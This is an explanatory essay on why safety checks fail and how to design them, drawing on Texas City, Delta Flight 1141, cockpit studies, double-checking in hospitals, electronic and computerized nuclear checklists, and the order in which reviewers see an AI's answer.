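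Hendricks and colleagues tested the design of the statements, not their position, so these results neither support nor contradict Wogalter's. It is also unclear why an icon should make things worse. Perhaps workers have seen so many that they take an icon as a sign of standard text they can skip. Chemical Processing's *Study Evaluates Effectiveness Of Warning Symbols* reports that compliance varied between procedures in an earlier trial in a virtual warehouse, so the task may matter as well as the symbol.

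*Why Warnings Fail* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2004) argued that laboratory findings on warning format conflicted and that there was little evidence from real use. It argued that warnings mostly fail because users do not notice them, do not think about risk, or decide that the precaution is not worth the trouble. The newer experiments fit this view fairly well, at least for boxes and icons. A precaution important enough to need a red triangle is probably safer as a numbered step with its own check-off space, or as a hold point before the hazard.

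### Procedures that crews no longer follow

A well-placed check has no effect if the crew has stopped using the procedure. The computer records at Texas City covered the tower's last 19 start-ups, including the fatal one. In 15 of them, the liquid rose beyond the range of the transmitter, although the procedure called for a reading of 50 percent. The crew kept both the level within range and the pressure within its alarm limits in only one of the 19.

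The operators filled the tower high because they knew from experience that if the level fell too low, the flow to the furnace could stop, which would interrupt the start-up and might damage the furnace tubes. They were not aware of the danger of overfilling, and the procedure did not explain it. Managers certified the procedure every year as up to date. After the explosion, BP said that following the procedure would have prevented it. That may be true, but crews had been departing from the procedure for five years, and no one in management had corrected them or the text.

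Bullemer and colleagues analysed incident reports from the process industries and found that most procedural failures happened in abnormal situations, where a written sequence is least likely to fit. Mitchell, writing for Texas A&M University, describes a study of workers by Peres and Hendricks. Of the individual characteristics they examined, thinking procedures useful was the best predictor of having fewer incidents and near misses. This is a correlation, and workers at badly run plants may have both worse procedures and more incidents. In *Why is good procedure design important?*, Britain's safety regulator, HSE, lists relying too much on procedures to control risk among the main causes of procedural problems.

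Before moving a critical check, a designer should therefore find out what crews actually do at that point. If the level is always at 99 percent when the procedure specifies 50, crews will only tick a check written for 50 or mark it "not applicable".

### Whether "confirm" steps are skipped most

GATEKEEPER claims that steps beginning with "confirm" are perhaps the most likely to be skipped. If so, every verification step on an operator's list would be at greater risk of being skipped because it calls for a check. The note gives no figures, only a statement that most of its ideas come from James Reason's 1990 book *Human Error*.

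Texas City does not clearly support the claim. The crew and supervisors left many checks undone, but operators departed just as freely from instructions to do something. They filled the tower too high, kept the outlet valve on manual and heated the liquid too fast, most of which they had done before. Investigators also look for every check that could have caught a fault, so their reports are bound to contain many missed checks. The nuclear estimates do not support the claim either, because they do not distinguish checks from actions.

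There is a better argument for a weaker claim, that people are less likely to notice a skipped check than a skipped action. GATEKEEPER points out that a skipped step corrects itself if the next one cannot be done without it. An operator who forgets to open a valve gets no flow, but one who forgets to confirm that it is open gets no flow only if it was closed. If the valve is already open in 98 starts out of 100, skipping the check has no consequence in those 98, and the operator may learn that the check does not matter.

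Researchers could test the original claim by giving crews the same procedure, with every step in the same position, and swapping between crews which steps are worded as checks and which as actions. No such experiment seems to exist. Researchers would have to watch the crews, because a skipped check usually leaves no trace in the plant's records.

A designer can improve a critical check without knowing the answer, by making the next step depend on the check. The detergent plant could fit a shutdown switch that releases its key only when the shutdown is enabled, and require that key to start the transfer pump. An operator who skipped the check would then discover the omission when trying to start the pump.

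## Checks that are answered without looking

An operator at the detergent plant had to enable the shutdown to get the key to the transfer pump, but designers can tie few checks to the equipment this directly. For most items, the only evidence of a check is a spoken answer or a tick, and an operator can give either without looking.

### The flap answer on Delta Flight 1141

On 31 August 1988, a Delta Air Lines Boeing 727 tried to take off from Dallas–Fort Worth with its flaps retracted. It stayed in the air for about 22 seconds, then hit an antenna beyond the runway and crashed, killing 14 of the 108 people on board. When the crew had reached the flap item on the checklist, the second officer called "flaps" and the first officer answered "fifteen, fifteen, green light" in less than a second, according to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1989).

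That was the correct answer for an aircraft ready to take off. The two fifteens are the readings on the inboard and outboard flap gauges, and the green light comes on when the panels on the front of the wing are out. A hurried look at the gauges could have misled the first officer, because the needles are horizontal at both 0 and 15 degrees and only point in opposite directions. But a dark lamp is harder to mistake for a green one, and the NTSB concluded that he had answered without looking.

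The crew had shut down one engine to save fuel in the queue and had put off part of their checklists until they restarted it. About 15 seconds after the restart, the tower cleared them past the aircraft ahead and onto the runway. The two officers then went through the last ten items in 22 seconds. The captain was steering and the second officer was reading, so they probably didn't look at the gauges either. Some of the Delta pilots and managers interviewed by investigators did not know which crew member was responsible for verifying the flaps.

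The Los Angeles Times' *Post-Crash Survey Faults Delta for Continued Cockpit ‘Lapses’* reported that all three crew members said afterwards they were sure the flaps had been in the right position. At the public hearing, they testified that they would have checked the indicators by habit, but none of them remembered doing so on that flight. Asking operators whether they looked is therefore a poor way to find checks that were answered without looking.

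The takeoff warning horn should still have alerted the crew to the error, but it did not sound. Mechanics had replaced it three weeks earlier because it was weak and intermittent, but the fault may have been elsewhere in the system. As the engines came up to power, the second officer noticed that a green light for the air-conditioning system had not come on. The light was off because the flaps were up, but he did not mention it because the flight did not need that system.

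### What crews missed on 60 ordinary flights

Berman's cockpit observations show that checks also fail on uneventful flights. Besides the 194 deviations from checklist procedure, Dismukes and Berman report 391 in monitoring and 314 in flying the aircraft and setting up its systems. The monitoring deviations were 211 late or missing callouts, 113 omitted verifications, and 67 occasions when pilots were not watching what the aircraft was doing.

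Someone caught only 18 percent of all these deviations, and the share varied greatly with the type:

| Deviation | Instances | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Required verification left out | 113 | 1% |
| Callout late or left out | 211 | 6% |
| Aircraft's state or position not monitored | 67 | 13% |
| Checklist item answered without looking | 43 | 16% |
| System set wrongly | 62 | 52% |
| Autopilot control panel set wrongly | 18 | 78% |

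Pilots can often see the effect of a wrong setting but rarely that of an omitted check. Dismukes and Berman examined the consequences of deviations on 31 of the flights and found that 89 percent had no discernible effect beyond weakening a safeguard.

The rate of 18 percent is low partly because Berman wrote down even trivial deviations, which another pilot might reasonably ignore, and could not tell whether the other pilot had missed a deviation or decided not to mention it. An earlier study of airline flights found that crews caught 36 percent of errors, and a simulator study found 63 percent.

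*Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010), a magazine account of the same observations, describes a case at an airline where a few of the Boeing 737s required the first officer to put the pressurization system into flight mode after starting the engines. On one flight the first officer left this out, perhaps because most of the fleet did not need it. The crew then ran two checklists that both included the relevant panel settings and missed the error each time.

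Berman recorded no more than two checklist deviations on 31 flights and between 3 and 13 on the other 29. Crews with many deviations before takeoff also tended to have many afterwards (the correlation was 0.54), so the differences between flights were probably due partly to the crews' habits, not only to the weather or the schedule.

### Expectation, habit and automation bias

Berman saw at least two kinds of wrong answer. One captain said the doors were closed while looking down into his flight bag, though the overhead panel showed an open cargo door. The captain who answered "On" when the air supply was off was looking at the switch. Berman and Dismukes call this second kind "looking without seeing", because the pilot sees the setting he expects. A remedy that only makes the operator look at the panel would have helped the first captain more than the second.

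A pilot strongly expects an item to be right because it nearly always is. He has usually set the switch a few minutes earlier and has found it in the correct position on hundreds of flights. He may also recall setting the switch today when he is really remembering yesterday. Airline procedures often make this worse by not specifying whether the pilot must look again or may answer from memory. Some items, such as whether the ground crew has signalled that its equipment is clear, can only be answered from memory.

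Habit then speeds up the exchange. Reading each item and looking at each control feels slow to someone who knows the list by heart, particularly when the flight is late. Pilots can feel the effect of poor handling in the landing, but they get no similar feedback when they stop looking at the controls during a checklist.

Automation bias gives operators another reason not to look, because they assume the equipment has checked for itself. The pilots on Berman's flights were supposed to call out "one thousand to go" before reaching each assigned altitude. They omitted the call or made it late 137 times, often because they were waiting for an automatic chime that sounds at the same point. Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews missed the call about a third of the time. This usually does no harm, because the autopilot levels the aircraft whether or not anyone makes the call. But if a pilot has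 set the autopilot wrongly, it may not be preparing to level off and the chime may not sound, so a pilot who waits for the chime loses his own check when he needs it.

### Answers that the operator cannot guess

A common remedy is to have the operator state the value on the instrument instead of answering "set" or "checked". On Delta 1141 the first officer did state a value, but he knew the flaps should be at 15 degrees, so he could give the expected answer from memory. At the hearing, the second officer described another flight on which a first officer had given the expected answer, "25", while the flaps were at 15.

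It is better to ask for something the checker cannot predict, as Nakata recommends in *Improving Human Reliability On Checking*. For example, the list could ask how bright a light is or when someone switched it on, instead of whether it is on. Nakata thinks yes-or-no questions invite a false "yes" because nearly everything in a workplace is in order, so the checker gets used to saying "yes". He supports this with reasoning and examples but has no measurements of how many errors the change would prevent.

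At the detergent plant, the supply tank level passes this test because any figure from 50 to 100 percent could be right. The dose rate may not, because an operator holding the batch sheet can copy the expected rate more easily than read the actual one from the pump. The plant could ask for the pump's reading first and keep the sheet in the control room, where somebody compares the two figures.

The high-level shutdown is harder, since the only acceptable answer is "enabled". Technicians could fit a seal with a new number each time they enable the switch, and the operator could write that number on the checklist. The seal would have to fit only when the switch is in the enabled position. Otherwise the number would show that the operator had been to the panel, but not that the shutdown was working.

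These questions take longer to answer than ticking a box, as Nakata acknowledges, so it makes sense to keep them for critical items. A busy operator who had to copy thirty numbers would have another reason to fill in the form later.

### Pointing at the control

One first officer on Berman's flights pointed at each item on the overhead panel as he called it out. This drew both pilots' attention to the switch and slowed the checklist a little. Some airlines similarly require one pilot to point to a new altitude in the selector and the other to confirm it aloud. Dismukes and Berman recommend the technique, although they did not compare crews who pointed with crews who did not.

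Pointing would probably have helped the captain who was looking into his bag, because he would have had to find the door indicator. It is less certain to help someone who is already looking at the switch and sees what he expects. It may still help by keeping his eyes there longer, since a glance of less than 0.3 seconds is too short to take in the information properly.

An operator who touches a switch can also feel its position, which is useful if "enabled" and "disabled" look alike. But the operator may move the switch by accident, so pointing is usually safer on a live panel.

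Either gesture can become as automatic as the spoken answer. Several pilots on Berman's flights turned on the taxi light after receiving clearance to land, as a reminder that they had it. Only one of them habitually looked at the light switch at 500 feet above the ground on every approach. The light was less useful to the others because they had no set moment for looking at it.

### One thing to look at per item

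A vague item lets an operator answer after doing only part of the check. One airline's "Hydraulics" item covered pump switches on the overhead panel and pressure gauges on the panel in front. Some pilots looked only at the switches before answering, and Berman and Dismukes suspect many did not realize they had left anything out.

Another airline used "Pressurization: checked" to cover four switches and two indicators. During the study it changed the item to "Bleeds and packs: on and auto", which names the switches but does not direct the pilot to the indicators. Dismukes and Berman suggest splitting the item in two, with the pilot answering the second part by giving either the mode or the pressure difference shown on the gauge. They acknowledge that this lengthens the checklist and adds another chance to miss an item.

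The best experimental evidence for specific wording comes from *Checking It Twice* (White and colleagues, 2010), in which nurses from an outpatient chemotherapy unit checked simulated infusion-pump treatments containing planted errors. The nurses used two checklists, one with more general reminders and one with more explicit steps. They found between 0 and 90 percent of the errors, depending on the type of error and the checklist. Adding an explicit instruction to check the patient's identification raised detection of identification errors by 65 percentage points.

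This effect is much larger than most checklist changes could be expected to produce, and unlike the aviation studies, it comes from a direct comparison. But the study was a simulation with far more errors than a real clinic has, so the nurses had more reason to be alert. A specific item also helps mainly with the error it names. White and colleagues thought explicit steps suited long mechanical tasks, and they left open how to help nurses switch between such tasks and clinical judgement.

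The detergent plant's item "Standby pump: available" would benefit from more specific wording. One operator may take it to mean that the pump has power, and another that it has no maintenance tag. "Standby pump: power light on, suction valve open" leaves less to interpretation, although it is strictly two items.

### What a second checker adds

When a check is important, the usual response is to have someone else repeat it. Swain and Guttmann's nuclear handbook estimates the probability that a checker will miss another person's error. For routine checking, the probability is 0.1 with a written list and 0.2 without one. It falls to 0.01 if the checker has to take an active part, for example by making a measurement, and rises to 0.5 when one member of a two-person team checks the other during a routine task. Like the handbook's other figures, these are largely expert judgement.

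On Berman's flights, 30 of the 62 wrongly set systems (48 percent) went uncaught, which is close to the figure of 0.5. The match may be a coincidence, since pilots found some of the other 32 errors for themselves.

Hospitals rely heavily on double checks of medicines. In *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018) observe that double checking is widespread in cancer care despite little evidence that it works, and suggest that nurses' faith in it may explain its spread. Double checks may also be far from complete in practice. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation exercise on giving opioids safely, hospital staff performed a median of one of the double check's seven items. The most common was checking the dose, which 48 percent did.

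Even a complete second check may add little if the same thing misleads both people. The handbook calls this dependence. Let $N$ be the chance that the second person would miss an error when working alone. If the first person has already missed it, the handbook's chance that the second person misses it too is

$$\frac{1+kN}{k+1},$$

where the analyst chooses $k$ to be 19 for low dependence, 6 for moderate, 1 for high and 0 for complete. With no dependence the chance is simply $N$. Suppose that each person, working alone, would miss a disabled shutdown 5 percent of the time (an invented figure):

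| Dependence | Second person misses it after the first has | Both miss it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1 time in 400 |
| Low | 10% | 1 in 205 |
| Moderate | 19% | 1 in 108 |
| High | 53% | 1 in 38 |
| Complete | 100% | 1 in 20 |

With high dependence, the pair still misses about half as many errors as one person would alone. Choosing a more careful second checker hardly helps. If that person missed only 2.5 percent of errors when working alone, the pair would still miss the disabled shutdown 1 time in 39. Reducing the dependence from high to low, with the same two people, would cut the misses by a factor of more than five. The formula is a convention for turning an analyst's judgement into a number, so these ratios are illustrative rather than measured.

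Two people checking the same thing can make the same mistake for several reasons. They may read the same confusing instrument, such as the 727's flap gauge, or have learned the same wrong rule. Nakata cites a finding that 10 to 15 percent of errors in typed data survived even when the data were entered twice and compared. The second person may also hear the first person's answer before looking, and then see what they expect to see.

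Rank also affects monitoring. When monitoring, captains caught 28 percent of the first officer's deviations, but first officers caught only 12 percent of the captain's. In simulator studies that Dismukes and Berman cite, first officers tended to hint at an error while captains gave commands. Both most often explained their silence by saying they had noticed the error but thought it too minor to correct. To encourage first officers to speak up, some captains say before the flight that they expect to make mistakes and want to hear about them.

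A good second check gives the two people different information and makes them compare it. Nakata describes how the crew of a steam locomotive received the token that allowed them to enter a section of track. The assistant took the token and asked the driver what shape its hole should be. The driver had to answer from his timetable without seeing the token. If either had the wrong section in mind, the shapes would probably not match, whereas a driver who was shown the token could have agreed that it looked right without checking.

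The detergent plant could do its dose-rate check the same way. The operator would radio the rate from the pump without having seen the batch sheet, and the supervisor would compare it with the sheet. An operator working alone could get some of the same benefit by writing down each reading before looking up what it should be.

### Verifying an automated diagnosis

When automation replaces the first checker, the operator has to decide how thoroughly to check its conclusion. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) studied this with 24 participants who ran a simulated process plant modelled on a spacecraft's life-support system. When a fault occurred, an automated aid diagnosed it and recommended what to do. Participants could open other displays to check the diagnosis.

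This design let the researchers measure empty checks, because they knew which readings a participant needed to verify each diagnosis and the computer recorded which ones the participant opened. Participants generally opened fewer than they needed. When the aid eventually gave a false diagnosis, some participants who had verified little followed it, but others who had also checked too little did not. All of those who followed it had verified little.

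The researchers also varied the training. All the participants learned that the aid could be wrong, but only some experienced it failing during practice. Those participants later verified its diagnoses more fully than those who had only been warned, although still not completely. This fits the idea that operators stop looking because they never find anything wrong. With only 24 participants in one laboratory task, the experiment cannot show how long the effect would last in a control room.

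Pilots could get similar practice in a simulator. Dismukes and Berman suggest that instructors privately ask one pilot to make a deliberate error, to see whether the other catches it. They also suggest recording eye movements, so that pilots can find out whether they looked at an item.

The detergent plant could occasionally introduce a fault deliberately. With the transfer pump locked off, a supervisor would disable the shutdown before the operator ran the checklist and see whether the operator reported it. One such test a month would not measure performance precisely, because an operator who found all twelve faults in a year could still be missing as many as 22 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. The main benefit would be that operators who looked at the switch would sometimes find a fault. The supervisor would have to keep the pump's key until the shutdown was enabled again, since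 an operator who missed the fault could otherwise start the transfer with the shutdown disabled.

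## Electronic checklists that do part of the checking

A sensor on the detergent plant's shutdown switch could detect that the shutdown was disabled even if the operator never looked. An electronic checklist connected to that sensor would leave item 7 open until someone enabled the shutdown. Airliners have had such checklists since the 1990s, and some nuclear control rooms have similar systems for their procedures. These systems prevent several errors common with paper checklists, but they also give operators less reason to look at the equipment.

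### The checklist on the Boeing 777

*Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists* (Boorman, 2001) describes the electronic checklist Boeing built for its 777 airliner. A box on the screen surrounds the current item, then moves to the next incomplete one. If the crew breaks off to deal with something more urgent, the computer keeps their place. The computer marks some items, called sensed items, complete from sensor data. The flap item, for example, turns green only when the flaps are in the planned takeoff position. A pilot has to mark items without a sensor, such as a briefing. The words "CHECKLIST COMPLETE" appear only when every item is done.

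After a malfunction, some steps have to wait until later in the flight. The computer adds these to the approach or landing checklist, so the crew does not have to remember them. A similar feature could have helped the Denver crew that took off without fuelling, because the fuel item would have stayed open on the screen after they moved on.

| Failure with a paper list | What the 777's list does | What can still go wrong |
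|---|---|---|
| The crew skips an item or loses the place | Keeps the box on the incomplete item | The crew never returns to the list |
| A pilot answers without looking | Leaves a sensed item open if the setting is wrong | The item has no sensor, or the sensor is faulty |
| The crew skips one list and calls up a later one | Shows the skipped list first | The crew marks its unsensed items in a hurry |
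| The crew calls up no list at all | Nothing until someone opens the display | The aircraft takes off unchecked |

Boorman identifies 15 kinds of error that crews make with paper checklists. The 777's electronic checklist prevents or reduces all of them except the one in the last row, which some of the 777 crews in Barshi's column made.

An electronic checklist is more likely to catch a skipped checklist if the crew runs a later one. At Detroit in 1987, the Northwest crew skipped the taxi checklist, but the first officer read the before-takeoff checklist. On a 777, the taxi checklist would have appeared in place of the before-takeoff checklist, with the flap item still open. Boorman thinks this would very probably have prevented the crash.

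Boorman also discusses a DC-9 that landed at Houston in 1996 with its wheels up. The captain had skipped the item for setting the hydraulic pumps to high, so the flaps and landing gear did not extend normally. Boorman argues that the moving box would have stopped the accident at the start. That is probably true if the captain overlooked the item. But without a sensor on the pumps, a captain who expected them to be on could still have marked the item without looking.

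### Boorman's accident count

To estimate the benefit, Boorman searched for accidents between late 1978 and 2001 involving large Western-built jets with two-pilot cockpits. He narrowed several hundred accidents down to 81. Two Boeing employees, a 777 instructor and an expert on the design of the electronic checklist, then analysed these together.

For each accident, they estimated the probability $P_e$ that the crew had made a checklist error. They set it to 1 if the error was clearly documented, to between 0.40 and 0.75 if it was probable, and to 0 if another explanation was equally plausible. They then imagined the same flight with an electronic checklist and estimated the probability $P_V$ that it would have prevented the accident. The credit for each accident was

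$$P_e \times P_V.$$

An accident with a 50 percent chance of a checklist error and an 80 percent chance of prevention would therefore count as 0.4 of an accident prevented. The analysts did this for three versions of the list, of which only the 777's existed:

| Version | Accidents prevented |
|---|---|
| Keeps the place, but has no sensed items and no link to the aircraft's alerts | 8.3 |
| The 777's list | 15.2 |
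| The 777's list, plus an alert if a takeoff or landing checklist is incomplete | 19.5 |

Connecting the list to the aircraft nearly doubles the credit, partly because of sensed items and partly because the computer can bring up the right checklist when a system fails. This alert adds another 4.3 accidents to the credit, more than a fifth of the third version's total, although the only added protection is against failing to run the checklist at all.

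These numbers are expert estimates. Boorman acknowledges that the analysts were not unbiased and that nobody had tested their probabilities by experiment. The count could be too low, since the search missed some accidents and excluded three-person crews. It therefore leaves out Delta 1141, where a sensed flap item would have stayed open when the first officer answered "fifteen, fifteen, green light". But the method counts accidents prevented without subtracting any that electronic lists might cause. Boorman also did not make similar estimates for better training or better warning systems, so the study does not show that an electronic checklist is the best way to spend the money.

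### A simulator test of two designs

In *Electronic checklists*, Degani and Palmer (1991) tested whether crews perform differently when the computer does more of the checking. Twelve airline crews flew a four-leg trip in a NASA simulator. Four crews used a paper checklist, and four used each of two electronic ones. Segal (1994) describes the designs in more detail in *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications*, a later analysis of the videotapes.

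With the manual version, a pilot had to touch every item on the screen. The computer then checked the sensor and either moved on or turned the item amber. With the automatic version, the computer scanned the aircraft when a pilot opened the list and marked in green every item it sensed as complete, so the pilot dealt only with the rest. Sensors covered about 70 percent of the items, so a crew that had set up the aircraft correctly could get through most of a list by glancing at the green lines.

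Crews with the automatic version finished the after-start checklist significantly faster than the others. They were also faster on the taxi checklist, though the difference from paper could have been due to chance. A shorter list leaves less time for interruptions, but pilots may have saved some of the time by looking less at the controls.

Degani and Palmer reported evidence of a "potential down-side" to a checklist that fully duplicates the crew's own monitoring. The videotape analysis does not establish whether crews still looked at the controls for the green items, because Segal's coders did not record looks at the switches. They recorded when a pilot looked across at the other's checklist display, touched or pointed at his own, or pointed out of the window. Segal expected the automatic version to weaken the pilots' monitoring of each other, because a pilot who touches each line shows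 his colleague what he is checking.

The last leg gives some indirect evidence. A bird strike damaged both engines, the right one more severely, and a fire warning came on for nine seconds. All the crews landed safely, but some shut down the left engine, the less damaged one. One of the four crews using paper checklists made this mistake, compared with five of the eight using electronic checklists. The crews that kept both engines running had also discussed more information about the state of the aircraft. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) warned that such systems "may solve some problems but create others".

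The result is weak because there were so few crews. A gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear more than half the time even if the type of checklist made no difference. An experienced pilot who observed every flight from the cockpit also gave the crews with the automatic checklist the highest ratings, including 4.3 out of 5 for communication and decision-making, against about 3.9 for paper and 3.8 for the manual version. He could see which checklist each crew had, which may have influenced his ratings.

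### When the computer judges a nuclear procedure step

In a nuclear control room, a computer can go further and decide whether the plant meets the condition in a procedure step. The engineering standard IEEE 1786 sorts computerised procedures into three types, which Gertman, Le Blanc and Boring (2011), in *Review of Computerized Procedure Guidelines for Nuclear Power Plant Control Rooms*, set out roughly as follows:

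| What the system can do | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the procedure on a screen, with links between its parts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Show plant readings inside each step | No | Yes | Yes |
| Work out whether the step's condition is met | No | Yes | Yes |
| Send commands to equipment from the procedure | No | No | Yes |
| Work through a set sequence of steps when the operator starts it | No | No | Yes |

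For example, the crew's first step after a reactor trip is to confirm that the reactor has shut down. With Type 1, an operator reads the step and finds the indications on the control panels, as with a paper checklist. With Type 2, the readings appear beside the text, along with the computer's conclusion that the reactor has tripped. The operator is now supposed to check both the reactor and the computer's conclusion, but can easily accept the conclusion without checking either. With Type 3, the operator could also trip the reactor from the same page.

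Gertman and colleagues recommend letting operators call up the detailed logic behind a result. This would show which readings the computer used and might reveal that it had applied the wrong limit, but the operator would still need a different instrument to detect a false reading. Gertman and colleagues also warn that computerized checklists may remove a check between crew members. With paper, one operator reads out the step and another answers from the panel, but with a computer one person can see both the question and the answer.

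*Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms* (Fernandes, Bisio and Bye, 2024) reviews experience with such systems. Four French N4 reactors have had partly automated procedures since the late 1990s. Their crews had difficulty understanding the system's logic but tended to accept its recommendations when in doubt. In a 1998 incident at the Civaux plant, operators chose actions that the current procedure did not call for, and working outside the system slowed them down.

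In a simulator study of the AP1000 reactor, Taylor and colleagues (2018) made the computerised procedure system fail in several ways, including giving false results for steps. The operators always double-checked the steps, but they still sometimes missed the false results. Fernandes and colleagues think such errors are especially hard to detect when the system shows what the operator expects. Requiring operators to check a step therefore does not guarantee that they will notice a false result. Some operators also struggled to remember which step they were on after the automatic place-keeping failed, so crews that rely on it should practise going back to paper.

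At Halden, Bisio and Bloch (2023) gave operators a system that carried out most of a procedure automatically, along with a paper copy of the procedure. Most operators at first followed along on paper to check the system, then gradually put the paper aside as the system performed as expected. In a second round, the operators learned the system as a group beforehand, and nobody used the paper copy. These sessions show how soon operators may stop checking a system that works, but not how they would respond to one that failed. The operators liked the automation for long routine sequences but tended to take back control in more critical ones.

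### Better performance, less awareness

Qing, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance*, measured both sides of this trade-off in China. Twenty students of nuclear engineering and related subjects handled a simulated steam generator tube rupture three times. In random order, they used a paper procedure, an electronic copy with links, and a computer-based procedure that also displayed the readings and controls needed for each step. During each run, the experimenter froze the screens for three minutes and asked questions to measure situation awareness, meaning knowledge of what is happening in the plant and what is likely to happen next.

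| Computer-based procedure compared with paper | Difference |
|---|---|
| Operating performance | 21.9 points higher |
| Mental workload | 1.06 points lower |
| Situation awareness, overall | 16.5 percentage points lower |
| Noticing the state of the plant | 18.8 percentage points lower |
| Predicting what would happen next | 18.1 percentage points lower |

The students' understanding of what the readings meant did not differ significantly among the three versions. With the computer-based procedure, they mostly watched the screen that displayed it and paid less attention to the other three screens, even though the computer only collected the readings for each step and did not check them. An operator who works this way could complete every step and still miss a new failure elsewhere in the plant.

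Qing and colleagues found a reduction in mental workload, but when they analysed the six parts of the workload questionnaire separately, only physical demand differed significantly. The students may have saved effort mainly by searching and switching between displays less, and some of that searching had kept them informed about the plant. They also had no experience of running a reactor and worked alone, whereas real crews divide the job and have someone monitor the critical safety functions.

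One experiment suggests that a moderate amount of automation may be best. In *A Comparison of Three Types of Computer-Based Procedures*, Hall, Boring and colleagues (2023) assigned each of 27 people at Idaho National Laboratory, most of them interns, to one of the three IEEE types. Each person started up a simplified simulated plant three times and handled three losses of feedwater. Type 2 users tripped the plant least often, and during start-up they rated their own situation awareness higher than Type 3 users did. Type 1 users had the highest workload and the most unfinished runs.

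Hall and colleagues suggest that Type 2 may be the "sweet spot", but they call the findings preliminary. Their statistical test for plant trips treated about 150 runs by 27 people as independent, so a few error-prone participants could account for much of the difference. They also measured awareness by asking people how aware they felt, which is weaker evidence than Qing and colleagues' test of what people knew about the plant.

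The general pattern does appear in other work. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* cites a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which found that as automation increased, routine performance improved and workload fell, but situation awareness worsened, as did performance when people had to take over after a failure.

### Whether to drop what the computer monitors

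If a computer monitors an item continuously, a designer might take it off the operator's checklist. Boeing adopted this policy for the 757, but some airlines rejected it. The flight manual listed unmonitored items only if omitting them would directly harm normal operation.

Degani and Wiener report the arguments on both sides. Supporters said that computers are far more reliable monitors than people, and that a shorter list means less work and fewer chances of interruption. Opponents answered that computers fail despite their backups, and pointed to Northwest 255 and Delta 1141, whose takeoff warnings did not sound.

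Those accidents support the opponents' case less than they seem to, because they show that a human check can fail on the same flight as a warning. In both cases, the flap item was on the crew's checklist, and the crew still took off with the flaps up.

Suppose, for illustration, that a crew sets an item wrongly on 1 flight in 10,000, the warning fails 1 time in 100, and the checklist misses the error 1 time in 10. Without the item on the checklist, an error would go undetected once in a million flights. Adding it would reduce that to once in ten million, provided that the warning and the checklist fail independently. That improvement justifies a few extra seconds for the flaps, but not for an item whose error would cause only a minor delay. Thirty such minor items would make the list slower and more open to interruption. The airlines' objection is therefore persuasive for critical items,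 while Boeing's policy makes sense for most others.

Sensed items stay on the list but take the crew almost no time. But if the checklist and the takeoff warning use the same sensor, a single fault can turn the item green and keep the warning silent. A pilot who looks at a separate gauge does not depend on that sensor.

### Which checks a person should still make

If designers automate every check they can, operators check only the items that have no sensor, whether or not those items matter. At the detergent plant, sensors could probably cover everything except the strainer and the sample line. The operator would then personally check two of the least important items on the list and see the high-level shutdown only as a green line.

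It would be better to start from the critical items and ask how each one's sensor could mislead the operator. A sensor on the shutdown switch shows the switch's position, not whether the shutdown will work. Technicians who test the level switch sometimes disable the shutdown at the panel, which the sensor would detect. They might also bypass the shutdown with a temporary wire at the tank, which leaves the panel switch at "enabled".

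Suppose that out of 100 disabled shutdowns, 90 are disabled at the panel and 10 by a wire at the tank. Suppose that an operator who inspects both places without the computer's help misses 5 percent of each kind. These figures are invented.

| Who checks | Disabled shutdowns missed, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Operator alone | 5 |
| Computer alone | 10 |
| Computer, then an operator who inspects as carefully as before | 0.5 |
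| Computer, then an operator who trusts the green line and misses half of the wires | 5 |

The combination is ten times as good as the operator alone, but only if the operator keeps inspecting properly. An operator who relaxes because of the green line can cancel the whole benefit of the sensor. Looking at the panel switch again would add almost nothing, because the sensor already reports its position. The operator needs to look at the tank, which the computer has no information about.

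The plant could therefore let the computer check the supply level, the valves and most of the other non-critical items, so that the operator could concentrate on the shutdown, the strainer and the sample line. For item 7, the operator would go to the tank, look for a bypass wire and enter the result. The item would turn green only when the sensor showed the switch at "enabled" and the operator had reported no wire.

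## Whether a reviewer should see the AI's answer before judging the evidence

Suppose the detergent plant buys an AI that examines photographs of the tank and reports whether anyone has fitted a bypass wire. The operator is now also a reviewer who decides whether to accept the AI's answer. The checklist could show that answer beside the photographs or hide it until the operator has recorded their own judgement. Several experiments have directly compared these two sequences, which is rare for questions about the order of checks.

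### What each sequence does to the reviewer

In the AI-first sequence, the reviewer sees the evidence and the AI's answer together and then decides. In the judge-first sequence, the reviewer studies the evidence, records a provisional judgement, sees the AI's answer, and then keeps or revises the judgement.

Reviewers can anchor, or stay too close to the first answer, whether they see the AI's answer first or judge the evidence first. A reviewer who starts from the AI's answer may look only for reasons to reject it, which makes automation bias more likely. If reviewers form their own answer first, they may defend it against a better one.

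Judging the evidence before seeing the AI's answer should take more effort, because the reviewer must analyse every case without help and then reopen some. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compare this reopening to resuming a task after an interruption. They expected it to slow reviewers down considerably.

A variant of judge-first shows the AI's answer only when it conflicts with the reviewer's. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* compares this variant with continuously showing the AI's answer to pharmacists who verify pills. The variant demands less attention, but it interrupts a correct decision whenever the pharmacist is right and the AI is wrong.

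### X-rays and meals

Fogliato and colleagues tested showing the AI's output before and after the reviewer's own judgment, with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present. The AI gave a confidence score for every finding and flagged those at 60 percent or above. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start, and eight saw it only after recording their own diagnoses.

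When the AI flagged a finding, the AI-first group reported it 71 percent of the time and the judge-first group 65 percent. Whether this helped depended on whether the AI was right. For the findings that radiologists seldom dispute, the two groups' accuracy was as follows:

| Sequence | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | 96% | 62% |
| Judge first | 94% | 66% |

Across all findings, the AI-first group was 91 percent accurate and the judge-first group 90 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI alone scored 94 percent. These figures are not very informative, because only 7 percent of the findings were present, so a radiologist who answered "no" to everything would have scored 93 percent.

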